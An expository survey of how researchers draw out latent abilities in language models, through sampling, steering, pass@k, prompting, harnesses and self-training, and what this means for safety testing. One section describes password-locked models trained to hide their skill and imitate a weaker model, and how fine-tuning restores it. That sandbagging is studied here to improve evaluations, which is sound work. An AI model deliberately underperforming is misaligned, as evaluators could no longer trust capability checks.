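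The gain may disappear on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Karan and Du's sampler on Qwen3-4B-Base with problems from the AIME contest. The sampler scored 13.8% on the 2025 problems, compared with 13.3% for greedy decoding, and 10.0% on 90 older problems, compared with 11.1%. The share of responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. Sharpening favours solutions to which the model already assigns high probability, and on these problems a small model's most likely solutions are mostly wrong.

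### Models trained to hide an ability

It is hard to check whether these tests are accurate, because nobody has an independent record of which abilities a base model has. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by building models with a known ability. For the programming version, they trained a Deepseek model with 7 billion weights to write good code when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate the poor code of Pythia-1B, a much weaker model. They then tried to restore the hidden ability without the password.

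When the task called for a long answer, such as a program or a mathematical solution, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the lost performance. Using 512 demonstrations worked little better than using four. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full solution contains more information than a multiple-choice answer and is harder to memorise. (A choice between four letters carries at most 2 bits.)

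One demonstration cannot teach a model to program, so the ability must have been in the weights already. But elicitation did not always recover the full ability. When the task was to explain a mistake in code, fine-tuning on GPT-4's explanations never restored the model's full score. With demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their own best.

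Fine-tuning on one kind of problem often restored performance on other kinds too, even those locked with a different password. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers, could often restore the ability as well. These results matter to developers who need to know the most a model can do before they release it.

The experiment is a strong check on the definition based on further training, but fine-tuning had installed the lock, so fine-tuning may remove it unusually easily. An ability that nobody has suppressed, but that the model never learned to use, could be harder to bring out. However, Greenblatt and colleagues found broadly similar results for models that had the lock from the start of training.

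### Steering a base model

Researchers can also intervene inside the network. One method, steering, adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the numbers passed between two layers while the model writes. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used steering in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* to find out what reasoning models have that their base models lack. They compared nine pairs of models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion weights.

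They first used software to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 groups, based on the model's activations. The groups correspond roughly to behaviours such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. For each group, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that behaviour. The base model then wrote solutions while the reasoning model processed the same text. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

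Steering closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model when the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning alone. With steering on 11.5% of its tokens, Qwen2.5-32B rose from 69.5% to 95.5% on GSM8K, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. Steering closed about 11% of the gap for models that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions, a group that included one model with both kinds of training. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while copying a stronger model adds new ones.

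Checks on a small and a large pair of models support part of this. The full method closed 77% of the gap on average, but only 20% to 28% when the behaviour was chosen at random. Steering with random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

However, the base model could not have done this alone, because the reasoning model determined when to steer and supplied the text used to train the vectors. The result is evidence that the base model can carry out the steps, but not that it can organise them into a solution. The method also closed less of the gap on harder problems. On MATH-500, it closed 50% for the 7-billion-weight model and 60% for the 32-billion-weight model.

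*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that backtracking, which is going back to try another approach, was even less complete in a base model. The base model and its reasoning version had nearly parallel vectors for backtracking. Adding either vector made the reasoning model backtrack but didn't have that effect on the base model, so only the reasoning model had learned to act on whatever the vectors represent. Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors specifically to change the base model's next token, which may be why they had more success.

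### Hundreds of attempts at each problem

Another way to compare a base model with its trained version is to give both many attempts. The measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each sample is right with probability *p*, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Since *p* is unknown, researchers draw *n* samples, count the *c* correct ones and compute:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

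C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples out of *n*, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct sample. With two correct answers in ten samples and *k* = 3, the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The simpler formula with *p* = 0.2 gives 49%, and it is too low on average. Researchers then average the estimates over all the problems in a test.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@*k* to test whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems. In this kind of training, a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores, in per cent, before training and at three points during it. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad problems.

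| Stage | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Yue and colleagues found that training nearly tripled a model's score on Omni-MATH when it had one attempt at each problem. With 256 attempts at each, however, the base model solved about 43 more of the 821 test problems than the fully trained one. They found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures. They concluded that the training makes the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also causes it to lose some others.

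Suppose, for example, that a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0.1%. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 6% to 30%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves the second only 23% of the time.

Yue and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that base models consistently overtake the trained ones on all benchmarks. When they compared six training algorithms, all six trained models were still slightly ahead of the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts, and three were ahead on Omni-MATH's test problems. The differences were about a point or less, so these results are better described as ties.

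Of 51 programming problems, the trained model solved 20 and the base model it was trained from solved 23. Only one of the trained model's 20 was a problem the base model had not solved. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

Yue and colleagues used a quite different method from Venhoff and colleagues, but they also found that training a model on a stronger model's output adds more than reinforcement learning does. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

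Researchers still disagree in 2026 about what reinforcement learning adds. A follow-up to Karan and Du's paper, also called *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), describes growing evidence that reinforcement learning concentrates on solutions the base model already favours. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if the training problems follow a planned sequence, or curriculum. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* attributes the effect to a few decisions that the base model would not make.

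The case for a curriculum is plausible because reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model produces. Yue and colleagues drew eight attempts per problem in training. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1% chance of producing a correct answer in eight, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Practice on easier problems could raise that rate until the model solves harder ones often enough to learn from them. Yue and colleagues' longest run in this comparison was 450 steps on 2,000 problems, and they left open whether a model trained in a much larger run would overtake the base model.

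### One right answer in a thousand

If a model is right once in 1,000 samples, its pass@1000 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A researcher who uses pass@1000 would say that the model can usually solve the problem, even though a user who asks once would conclude that it can't. Larger values of *k* make this disagreement worse. At any temperature above zero, every text has some probability, so with enough samples even a model with random weights would eventually write a correct proof. *Power-SMC* describes reinforcement learning as concentrating on likely texts that "already had nonzero probability" in the base model, a condition that every text meets.

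This problem arises in practice on AIME, where Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 samples per question. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per question would get the right answer at least once on about 64% of the questions, or 19 of 30.

Because the base model could have guessed some correct answers, the researchers read its solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the model answered 25 problems correctly at least once but less than 5% of the time, and it gave at least one valid solution for 24 of them. On AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found valid solutions for five of six such problems. Guessing therefore cannot account for most of these successes, although six AIME problems is a very small sample. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, since a guess will hardly ever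 pass a set of tests.

But even a careful reader can accept a flawed solution. In one solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct, the base model works on a problem about 900 residents who own various things. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, which is 100 too low. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel and the final answer, 73, is right.

Latent ability therefore can't be defined as "some chance of a right answer." A definition based on a success rate can work if researchers report the number of samples and compare the result with guessing. They still have to choose a cut-off, and a success rate of one in ten supports a much stronger claim than one in a thousand.

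A stricter version of the sampling definition requires a method that picks out the right answer without knowing it in advance. Chain-of-thought decoding, Karan and Du's sampler, and self-consistency all meet this requirement. Pass@*k* meets it only when there is a reliable checker, such as a set of tests for a program. With such a checker, even an ability that shows up once in a thousand attempts can be useful to someone willing to pay for the attempts.

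The definition based on prompts is sound if the prompt is short and works on many different problems, because it then has no room for the answers. The definition based on further training is sound if the training is too slight to teach the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues' single demonstration meets that condition. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem. That is about 460,000 attempts, too many to count as merely bringing out an ability.

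PaLM 2-L's skill at school word problems counts as latent under both the prompt definition and the stricter sampling definition. The model scored only 55% on four coin flips, which is close to guessing, so it shows little sign of a latent ability on that task. On a similar coin task in Wei and colleagues' tests, LaMDA scored 99.6% with the best exemplars, but those exemplars also showed the model how to work out the answer.

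## Prompting gains under controlled tests, 2023 to 2026

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K by 30 points in 2022. In 2023, researchers converted gains from prompting into equivalent amounts of training compute, so that they could be compared with the gains from training a larger model. By 2026, others had retested the old methods to see whether they still helped newer models that write out their steps without being prompted to.

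### Gains measured in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as prompts, tools, voting and light fine-tuning. They estimated each technique's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique.

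Usually nobody has trained the model that would match *p*\* exactly. Davidson and colleagues therefore looked for a small model that, with the technique, beat a larger one without it. Dividing the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's gave them a lower bound on the gain.

The estimate for chain of thought uses Wei and colleagues' results with PaLM. The 62-billion-parameter model solved 29.9% of GSM8K problems with chain of thought, while the 540-billion-parameter model solved 17.9% when it gave only answers. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size. Chain of thought therefore improved performance by at least as much as multiplying training compute by 540/62, or about 9.

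The smaller model scored 12 points higher, so the true factor must be larger, but the data don't show by how much. A straight line through the two models' answer-only scores, plotted against the logarithm of compute, would put it at about 200, but that would mean guessing the score of a model about 23 times larger than the largest PaLM. Davidson and colleagues tried a similar fit for a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on mathematical papers and combined with voting. The fit gave a gain of 1,200,000 on one test, and they judged some of their fitted figures implausibly high.

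Chain of thought also costs more to run. The worked solutions in Wei and colleagues' exemplars were up to ten times as long as the bare answers, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that the cost per question rises up to tenfold. The increase hardly matters to someone who only wants to show that a model can solve a problem, but for a company that answers millions of questions a day, a larger model that answers directly could be cheaper.

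The gain factor also depends on model size. PaLM with 8 billion weights scored slightly lower on GSM8K with chain of thought than without it, so its factor was below 1.

Estimates of the gain from few-shot prompting range from a factor of about 2 to more than 26. On PhysicalQA, a test of common sense about everyday objects, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights and several exemplars beat one with 13 billion weights and a single exemplar, a difference in size of about 2 times. On SuperGLUE, the 6.7-billion-weight model with exemplars beat the 175-billion-weight model without any, a difference of 26 times.

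The SuperGLUE figure is sensitive to how the test scores answers. In Brown and colleagues' table, the 1.3-billion-weight model with exemplars (60.0) beat the largest model without them (58.2), which would make the factor about 135. But the largest model scored zero on WiC, one of the eight tasks. If it had scored 50% there, its average would be about 64.5. The 1.3-billion-weight model would no longer beat it, but the 13-billion-weight model (66.9) still would, so the factor would be at least 13, possibly a tenth of the first estimate.

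### Smaller gains in a second estimate

Davidson and colleagues also estimated the gain from chain of thought with newer models, using scores that Lanham and colleagues published in 2023. They drew a line through the scores that two models, with 52 billion and 175 billion weights, got without chain of thought. They then used the line to estimate how large a model without chain of thought would have to be to match the smaller model's score with chain of thought. On seven of eight tests, the gain was between 1.2 (MMLU) and 2 (HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely ending to a passage).

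The eighth test, AQuA's algebra problems, gave 0.05, as if chain of thought had the same effect as cutting training compute by 95%. Davidson and colleagues call this figure meaningless. Chain of thought raised the 175-billion-weight model's accuracy on AQuA by more than 10 points. The figure was this low because the larger model had done worse than the smaller one, so the line sloped downwards and the formula matched a better score to a smaller model.

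They give two reasons for the lower figures. Most of the eight tests involve little mathematics, the subject in which written steps help most, and Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which made it easy to beat. The gain of 9 therefore reflects the larger model's weakness as well as the value of the prompt.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. For each technique they relied mainly on one paper, often by the technique's inventors, who had reason to choose tests that showed it at its best. When a paper allowed several comparisons, they generally kept the one with the highest gain. They had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the whole set was informative, with most techniques worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Averaging over many techniques reduces random errors but not the bias from picking favourable cases, so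 the typical gain may be smaller than that. They also expected diminishing returns from combining techniques but had too little data to measure them.

### Politeness, orders and expert personas

Users often advise each other to be polite to a model or give it a role to play. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, the first of a series from the Wharton School, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of politeness on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They asked each model the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, 100 times per question with each wording. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question".

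Tone made a large difference to some questions. On one, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 points between the polite request and the order, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. With 100 answers per wording, chance would rarely produce a gap much above 20 points on any of the 198 questions, so the largest gaps are probably real. But the gaps cancelled out over the whole test. GPT-4o mini did somewhat better when asked politely, giving mostly right answers on 6.6% more of the questions, while GPT-4o did slightly better when ordered. Only GPT-4o mini's difference was statistically significant, and with 18 comparisons among three wordings, there was roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing a result that strong by luck.

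A user can't exploit the effects on single questions, because nobody knows in advance which questions a model will answer better when the prompt includes "please". Meincke and colleagues could not explain the pattern.

The instruction about how to lay out the answer mattered more. When the researchers removed it, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right all 100 times fell by 8.6 points, and GPT-4o mini's share fell by 12.1. The share that each model got right more than half the time hardly changed. The instruction seems to have made the models more consistent without teaching them any science. (The temperature was 0, but a model on a company's servers can still vary, probably because small rounding differences change which token comes out on top.)

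One of the report's conclusions understates the models' performance. GPT-4o answered about 30% of the questions correctly in all 100 trials, and the report treats this as no better than guessing because a single guess is right 25% of the time. But someone guessing among four options would almost never get the same question right 100 times in a row.

Personas have not done well in repeated tests either. In *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability*, Vaugrante et al. (2025) retested several published techniques, including ExpertPrompting, in which the model answers as an expert in the subject. They used hand-checked questions from five sets covering common sense, arithmetic and science, and found almost no statistically significant differences. The tests could have missed small effects, but the results suggest that the original papers overstated the techniques'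 benefits. Battle and Gollapudi had also found no clear pattern when they added cheerful remarks to their prompts.

### Exemplars that lower the score

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2022 comparisons on GSM8K with three models of 7 or 8 billion weights: Mathstral, which Mistral trained for mathematics; Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with good mathematical scores; and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model with no particular training in reasoning. The researchers chose exemplars at random, either from the solutions that came with the data set or from correct solutions that the model itself had written earlier, and averaged the scores over ten runs.

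The table shows the results in per cent. For prompts with exemplars, it gives the best score across all the numbers of exemplars and ways of reading the answer tested.

| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars from the data set | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| The model's own solutions as exemplars | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |
| Question only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |

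Mathstral scored almost ten points lower when it was given human-written solutions as exemplars than when it was given only the question. Pushkin and colleagues could not reproduce the 77.1% that Mistral had reported for the model with exemplars, and that figure is also well below the model's score with the question alone.

The paper's text overstates how much exemplars lower Qwen's score. It gives 83.4% as the best score with exemplars from the data set, five points below the score for the bare question. But the paper's table shows a score of 87.6% with four exemplars, only one point below the bare question. The 83.4% is the highest score only when a fixed rule is used to extract the answers.

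Pushkin and colleagues explain the losses as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. In 2022, exemplars prompted a model to write out steps that it would otherwise have skipped. Developers have since trained models on large numbers of worked solutions, so many models write out steps whenever they are given a mathematics problem. Exemplars now add little guidance to these models, but the model still has to copy an unfamiliar style and layout. The results with the models' own solutions support this explanation. Mathstral scored up to 83.6% with exemplars it had written in its usual style, almost exactly its score without any. The human solutions may also have lowered scores because they were short, since a model that imitates them writes down fewer intermediate results.

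Llama is the exception that best fits the explanation. On one problem about mixing two fruit drinks, it first gave the answer as 16 litres, then worked out the correct 15 litres, but kept calculating and returned to 16. In Wei and colleagues' tests, writing the answer before the reasoning had cancelled the benefit. The old phrase makes the model start with the steps, and it raised Llama's score by 14 points. Mathstral and Qwen each gained 2.3 points, or about 30 problems.

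Part of the decline since 2022 comes from models making fewer errors that the phrase could fix. The phrase removed about a third of text-davinci-002's errors on GSM8K, compared with 14% of Mathstral's, 20% of Qwen's and 43% of Llama's. By that measure, the phrase helps less than it did on models with mathematical training, but the decline is smaller than the fall from 30 points to two suggests.

These are small models from 2024, tested on a benchmark where scores were already close to the maximum. Pushkin and colleagues predict that the phrase will eventually stop helping at all, just as learned features replaced the hand-designed ones in older AI systems. Results from three models are not enough to show whether they are right.

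### 3.0% or 86.9% for the same solutions

The reference solutions in GSM8K end with four hash marks and the final number, and models are commonly scored by a program that searches their output for that pattern. Pushkin and colleagues compared this method with a second request that asks the model to return only its final answer as a number. They applied both methods to the same solutions.

With one exemplar, Qwen scored 3.0% by the rule (about 40 of 1,319 problems) and 86.9% with the second request (about 1,146). By the rule, 96.5% of its answers were invalid, mostly because a single exemplar was not enough to make it copy the hash marks. Of the few answers in the right form, about 86% were correct, which is consistent with the higher score.

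| Exemplars from the data set | Fixed rule | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 85.8 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 86.4 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 84.5 |

Qwen learned from its exemplars where to put the hash marks, but the last column shows that its arithmetic did not improve and may have become slightly worse. The middle column alone would give the false impression that it had learned arithmetic. An explicit instruction about the format had the same effect immediately, raising the rule-based score with one exemplar to 83.3%.

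Larger and newer models have the same problem. *The Metanym Game* (2026) gave GPQA Diamond to twelve models, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply, and asked them to end with a line containing the word "Answer" and a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82 of the 198 questions right, or 41%, because 103 of its replies were long solutions that ran out of space and contained no readable answer. Of the 95 readable replies, 86% were correct, though these may have been the easier questions. The researchers raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and asked the failed questions again, which left 13 unreadable replies.

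### Where a prompt still changes the result

Asking a model to reason step by step can still raise or lower its score substantially on tasks that are hard for models. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on written descriptions of the rooms in 100 simulated houses, once with a direct prompt and once with a request for chain of thought. On questions that required working out where things would be from a different viewpoint, chain of thought raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 32 points and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16.

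DeepSeek's gain fits the older explanations, since turning a scene around takes several operations that each depend on the last. Qwen's loss is harder to explain. On one viewpoint task that asks only for a yes or no, Qwen got 90% right in English but between 0% and 3% in most other languages. It can't have been tracking the scene reliably, so some of the correct answers it lost may have been lucky guesses. For most open-weight models, chain of thought also disrupted the strict format that the hardest tasks required, which lowers a score even if the reasoning is sound.

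Pan and colleagues showed that a prompt can still matter when the model would otherwise answer directly. They did not test models in a mode that produces long reasoning by default.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

On long tasks, the harness controls how much of its earlier work the model can see, and this can now affect results far more than a phrase in the prompt. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that come without instructions. A player has to work out each game's rules and goal by experiment, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

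In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the model, 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. These were the best results for each harness and came from different reasoning effort settings. At the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
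|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests. When the record of the game gets too long, the adapter replaces the older material with a condensed version, a process called compaction.

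OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's staff were puzzled by Sol's low score, so they read its attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model then had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When they kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI published only the combined effect, so the share due to each setting is unknown.

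A harness that throws away the model's reasoning after each move removes the kind of help that a scratchpad gives in long addition. This would explain why Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. It would also explain why the maximum-effort run cost $17,332 with the Provider Adapter and $26,098 with the Standard harness, since a model that keeps its reasoning doesn't have to repeat its work.

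ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and holds that a future general intelligence should manage with it. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use, which is reasonable, though the company also has a commercial interest in higher scores. Comparing scores across the two setups is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a very large improvement.

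Some harness changes bring smaller gains. The automatic search by Lee and colleagues improved on a good hand-built harness for Terminal-Bench by less than two points. ARC-AGI-3 shows how a harness can affect results when it withholds something the developer trained the model to rely on.

### Safety tests and the case for a margin

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, before deciding whether to release them. A low score may only reflect the wrong prompt or harness. A developer who tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness at low effort would have recorded 17.5%, while a customer using the other settings could have reached 98%.

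A plain prompt is still a sensible choice for comparing models. *Artificial Effort* (2026), which tests whether offers of pay change how well models perform, takes its main results from a neutral prompt with no such offer, as the cleanest measure of what each model can do. A safety tester instead wants to know how well a model could do for a determined user. The best score from all the prompts and harnesses tried is a lower bound on that performance. Further attempts can raise the bound but cannot rule out a better method.

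Lucky guesses and leaked answers can make a score too high to serve as a lower bound, and a prompt chosen as the best of many needs to be retested on new questions. Besides prompting, testers can try a short training run, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with their locked models.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that testers use the best techniques available and that developers then add a safety buffer, so that protective measures begin before a model's abilities become dangerous. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and treated a threshold as reached once the model passed half of the tasks. With a 10% success rate, a user who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success.

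Developers can learn little from the evidence about how large the buffer should be. A developer who looked only at the two points that "Let's think step by step" adds to Mathstral's score would choose a small buffer, which the 36-point difference between Astra's two scores at maximum effort would far exceed. Davidson and colleagues suggested that researchers look for a ceiling on the total gain from all such techniques together, which developers could use for planning.

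These techniques are cheap, which also creates a problem for regulators. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, which few organisations could afford, whereas almost anyone can try a new prompt. Rules that apply only to large training runs would miss improvements that users make afterwards. A developer that runs its model as an online service can monitor its use and block dangerous techniques as they appear, which Davidson and colleagues think would reduce the need for a buffer. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer do either, so the buffer has to be in place before release.

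## Whether the record shows improvement without understanding

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near", an essay answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass all human abilities by about 2045. Allen and Greaves argued that faster computers would not be enough without far smarter software, and that writing it would take "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (quoted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011). Without that understanding, they wrote, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity" (quoted on the web page *Existential risk from AI*).

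Allen and Greaves expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. Their main example was the brain, which gets harder to understand as researchers learn more because evolution has refined every circuit separately. The economist Arnold Kling, who quotes the passage in *The Complexity Brake*, thinks the same is true of cancer and macroeconomics, where researchers make a lot of progress before complexity slows them down.

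The essay therefore makes one claim about what progress requires and another about how fast it can go. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by the forecasting project AI Impacts, gives a looser requirement, which is that developers must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate one, or create something equivalent from scratch.

In his reply, Kurzweil mostly disputed the difficulty. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, but he estimated that the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information, so the wiring must be highly repetitive. He agreed that people would need to understand in detail how each type of neuron works, but remarked that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into the brain. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Lincoln Cannon (2011) argued that the singularity does not require understanding,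 because people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand.

A narrower claim is that an AI must understand its own network, rather than the brain, before it can improve itself, and that this gets harder as the network grows. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell how it does a sum by reading them. This claim extends Allen and Greaves's reasoning to a case they did not discuss, since their essay was about human cognition and came out nine years before GPT-3. Cannon's objection would apply to it as well.

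### What one counterexample can refute

The case against the narrower claim is short enough to set out in steps, using Kojima and colleagues' result on MultiArith.

1. If nobody can improve an AI system without knowing how its weights produce its answers, then nobody has ever done so.
2. Kojima and colleagues raised text-davinci-002's score from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding a phrase.
3. The model with the phrase is a better system for solving such problems than the model without it.
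4. Kojima and colleagues could not see the weights and did not know how they produced the answers.
5. Therefore, people can improve an AI system without that knowledge.

Anyone who agrees with Huang and Chang that prompting only draws out an ability will reject the third step, at least if "system" means the weights alone. The argument also has a person doing the improving, while the claim is about an AI that improves itself. The OPRO search is closer to self-improvement, because PaLM 2-L wrote the prompt "Break this down." for its own use and scored eight points higher with it than with "Let's think step by step". People had written the search software, but neither they nor the model inspected the weights.

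A single case can refute a claim that something never happens, but not a claim that it happens more and more slowly. Suppose that the difficulty of designing a system grows with the square of its ability, and that a team with an ability of 1 designs a system with an ability of 2. Given the same time and resources, that system can design one with an ability of 2.8, and the next two generations reach 3.4 and 3.7. Each generation improves on the last without needing to understand anything, but ability never exceeds 4.

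To test whether progress slows in this way, researchers would need to know how much effort each discovery in a series took. The prompting record does not include this, because nobody counted the hours that players spent on AI Dungeon or the prompts that researchers tried and discarded.

Allen and Greaves's original requirement, a science of cognition, also looks doubtful, for a different reason. Systems now solve most problems in mathematics contests such as AIME, and developers built them by training networks on text and rewarding correct answers, without first working out how people think. Allen and Greaves predicted that software would stall for lack of a science of cognition, and so far it hasn't stalled for that reason. This doesn't show that the same methods would lead to the singularity they were writing about.

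### A finite stock of ability

One objection is that prompting only brings out a limited set of abilities that training has already put into the weights. On GSM8K, adding "Let's think step by step" raised text-davinci-002's score by 30 points but Mathstral's by only two, and Mathstral's developers had already trained it to write out its steps. If every gain from prompting comes from abilities the model already has, the gains must run out, and a system that relies on them will stop improving.

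The tests of latent ability support much of this objection, at least for school word problems. But the objection does not show that improvement requires understanding, because developers also produced those latent abilities without mechanistic understanding. They chose the text, the design and the training method, and the training process set the weights. The objection is better taken as a claim about how long prompting will keep producing gains, which depends on whether prompting can add new abilities as well as bring out existing ones.

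It can, if researchers make the gain permanent by training a model on the chains of thought that a prompt has brought out. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, turned this into a cycle. (The name stands for "Self-Taught Reasoner".) It starts with a model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten exemplars with written reasoning:

1. Put the exemplars before each question and have the model write a chain of thought and an answer.
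2. Keep the chains that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, show it the right answer as a hint and ask for a chain that leads there. Keep those that arrive at the answer, and delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Use the new model to write the next set of chains, and repeat until the score stops rising.

For the third step, the prompt includes exemplars of how to reason from a hint. In one, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The reasoning, taken from Wei and colleagues' exemplars, is that the answer should be a place that holds groceries before checkout. The model then generates reasoning in this style for the questions it got wrong, and trains on it with the hints removed.

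The model was GPT-J, with 6 billion weights. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars with answers only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Exemplars with chains of thought | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

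On CommonsenseQA, the final model nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size. On GSM8K, the score more than tripled, but the model still solved only about 141 of 1,319 problems.

In the addition experiment, GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right with exemplars alone, and almost none of the longer ones. One round of training on its own scratchpads, with hints, raised its accuracy on two-digit sums to 32%. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% right across sums of one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on 10,000 sums without working. Without hints, the model generally did badly at one length until it was good at the length below. When Zelikman and colleagues later added longer sums to the training, the model solved many sums of nine and ten digits, lengths it had not been trained on.

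It is hard to call that a withdrawal, since there was so little to withdraw at the start. But the cycle still relied on outside information. The software used the answer key to choose which chains to keep, and the hints gave the model some of the key's answers.

### The same cycle without an answer key

In their discussion, Zelikman and colleagues suggested replacing the answer key with a majority vote over many samples, so that the method would need only questions. In the same month, March 2022, Wang and colleagues suggested training on voted answers to make a single answer from the trained model more accurate. Unusually for this record, researchers proposed the improvement in print before anyone had reported it. They based their reasoning on how voting behaves, not on the model's layers or weights.

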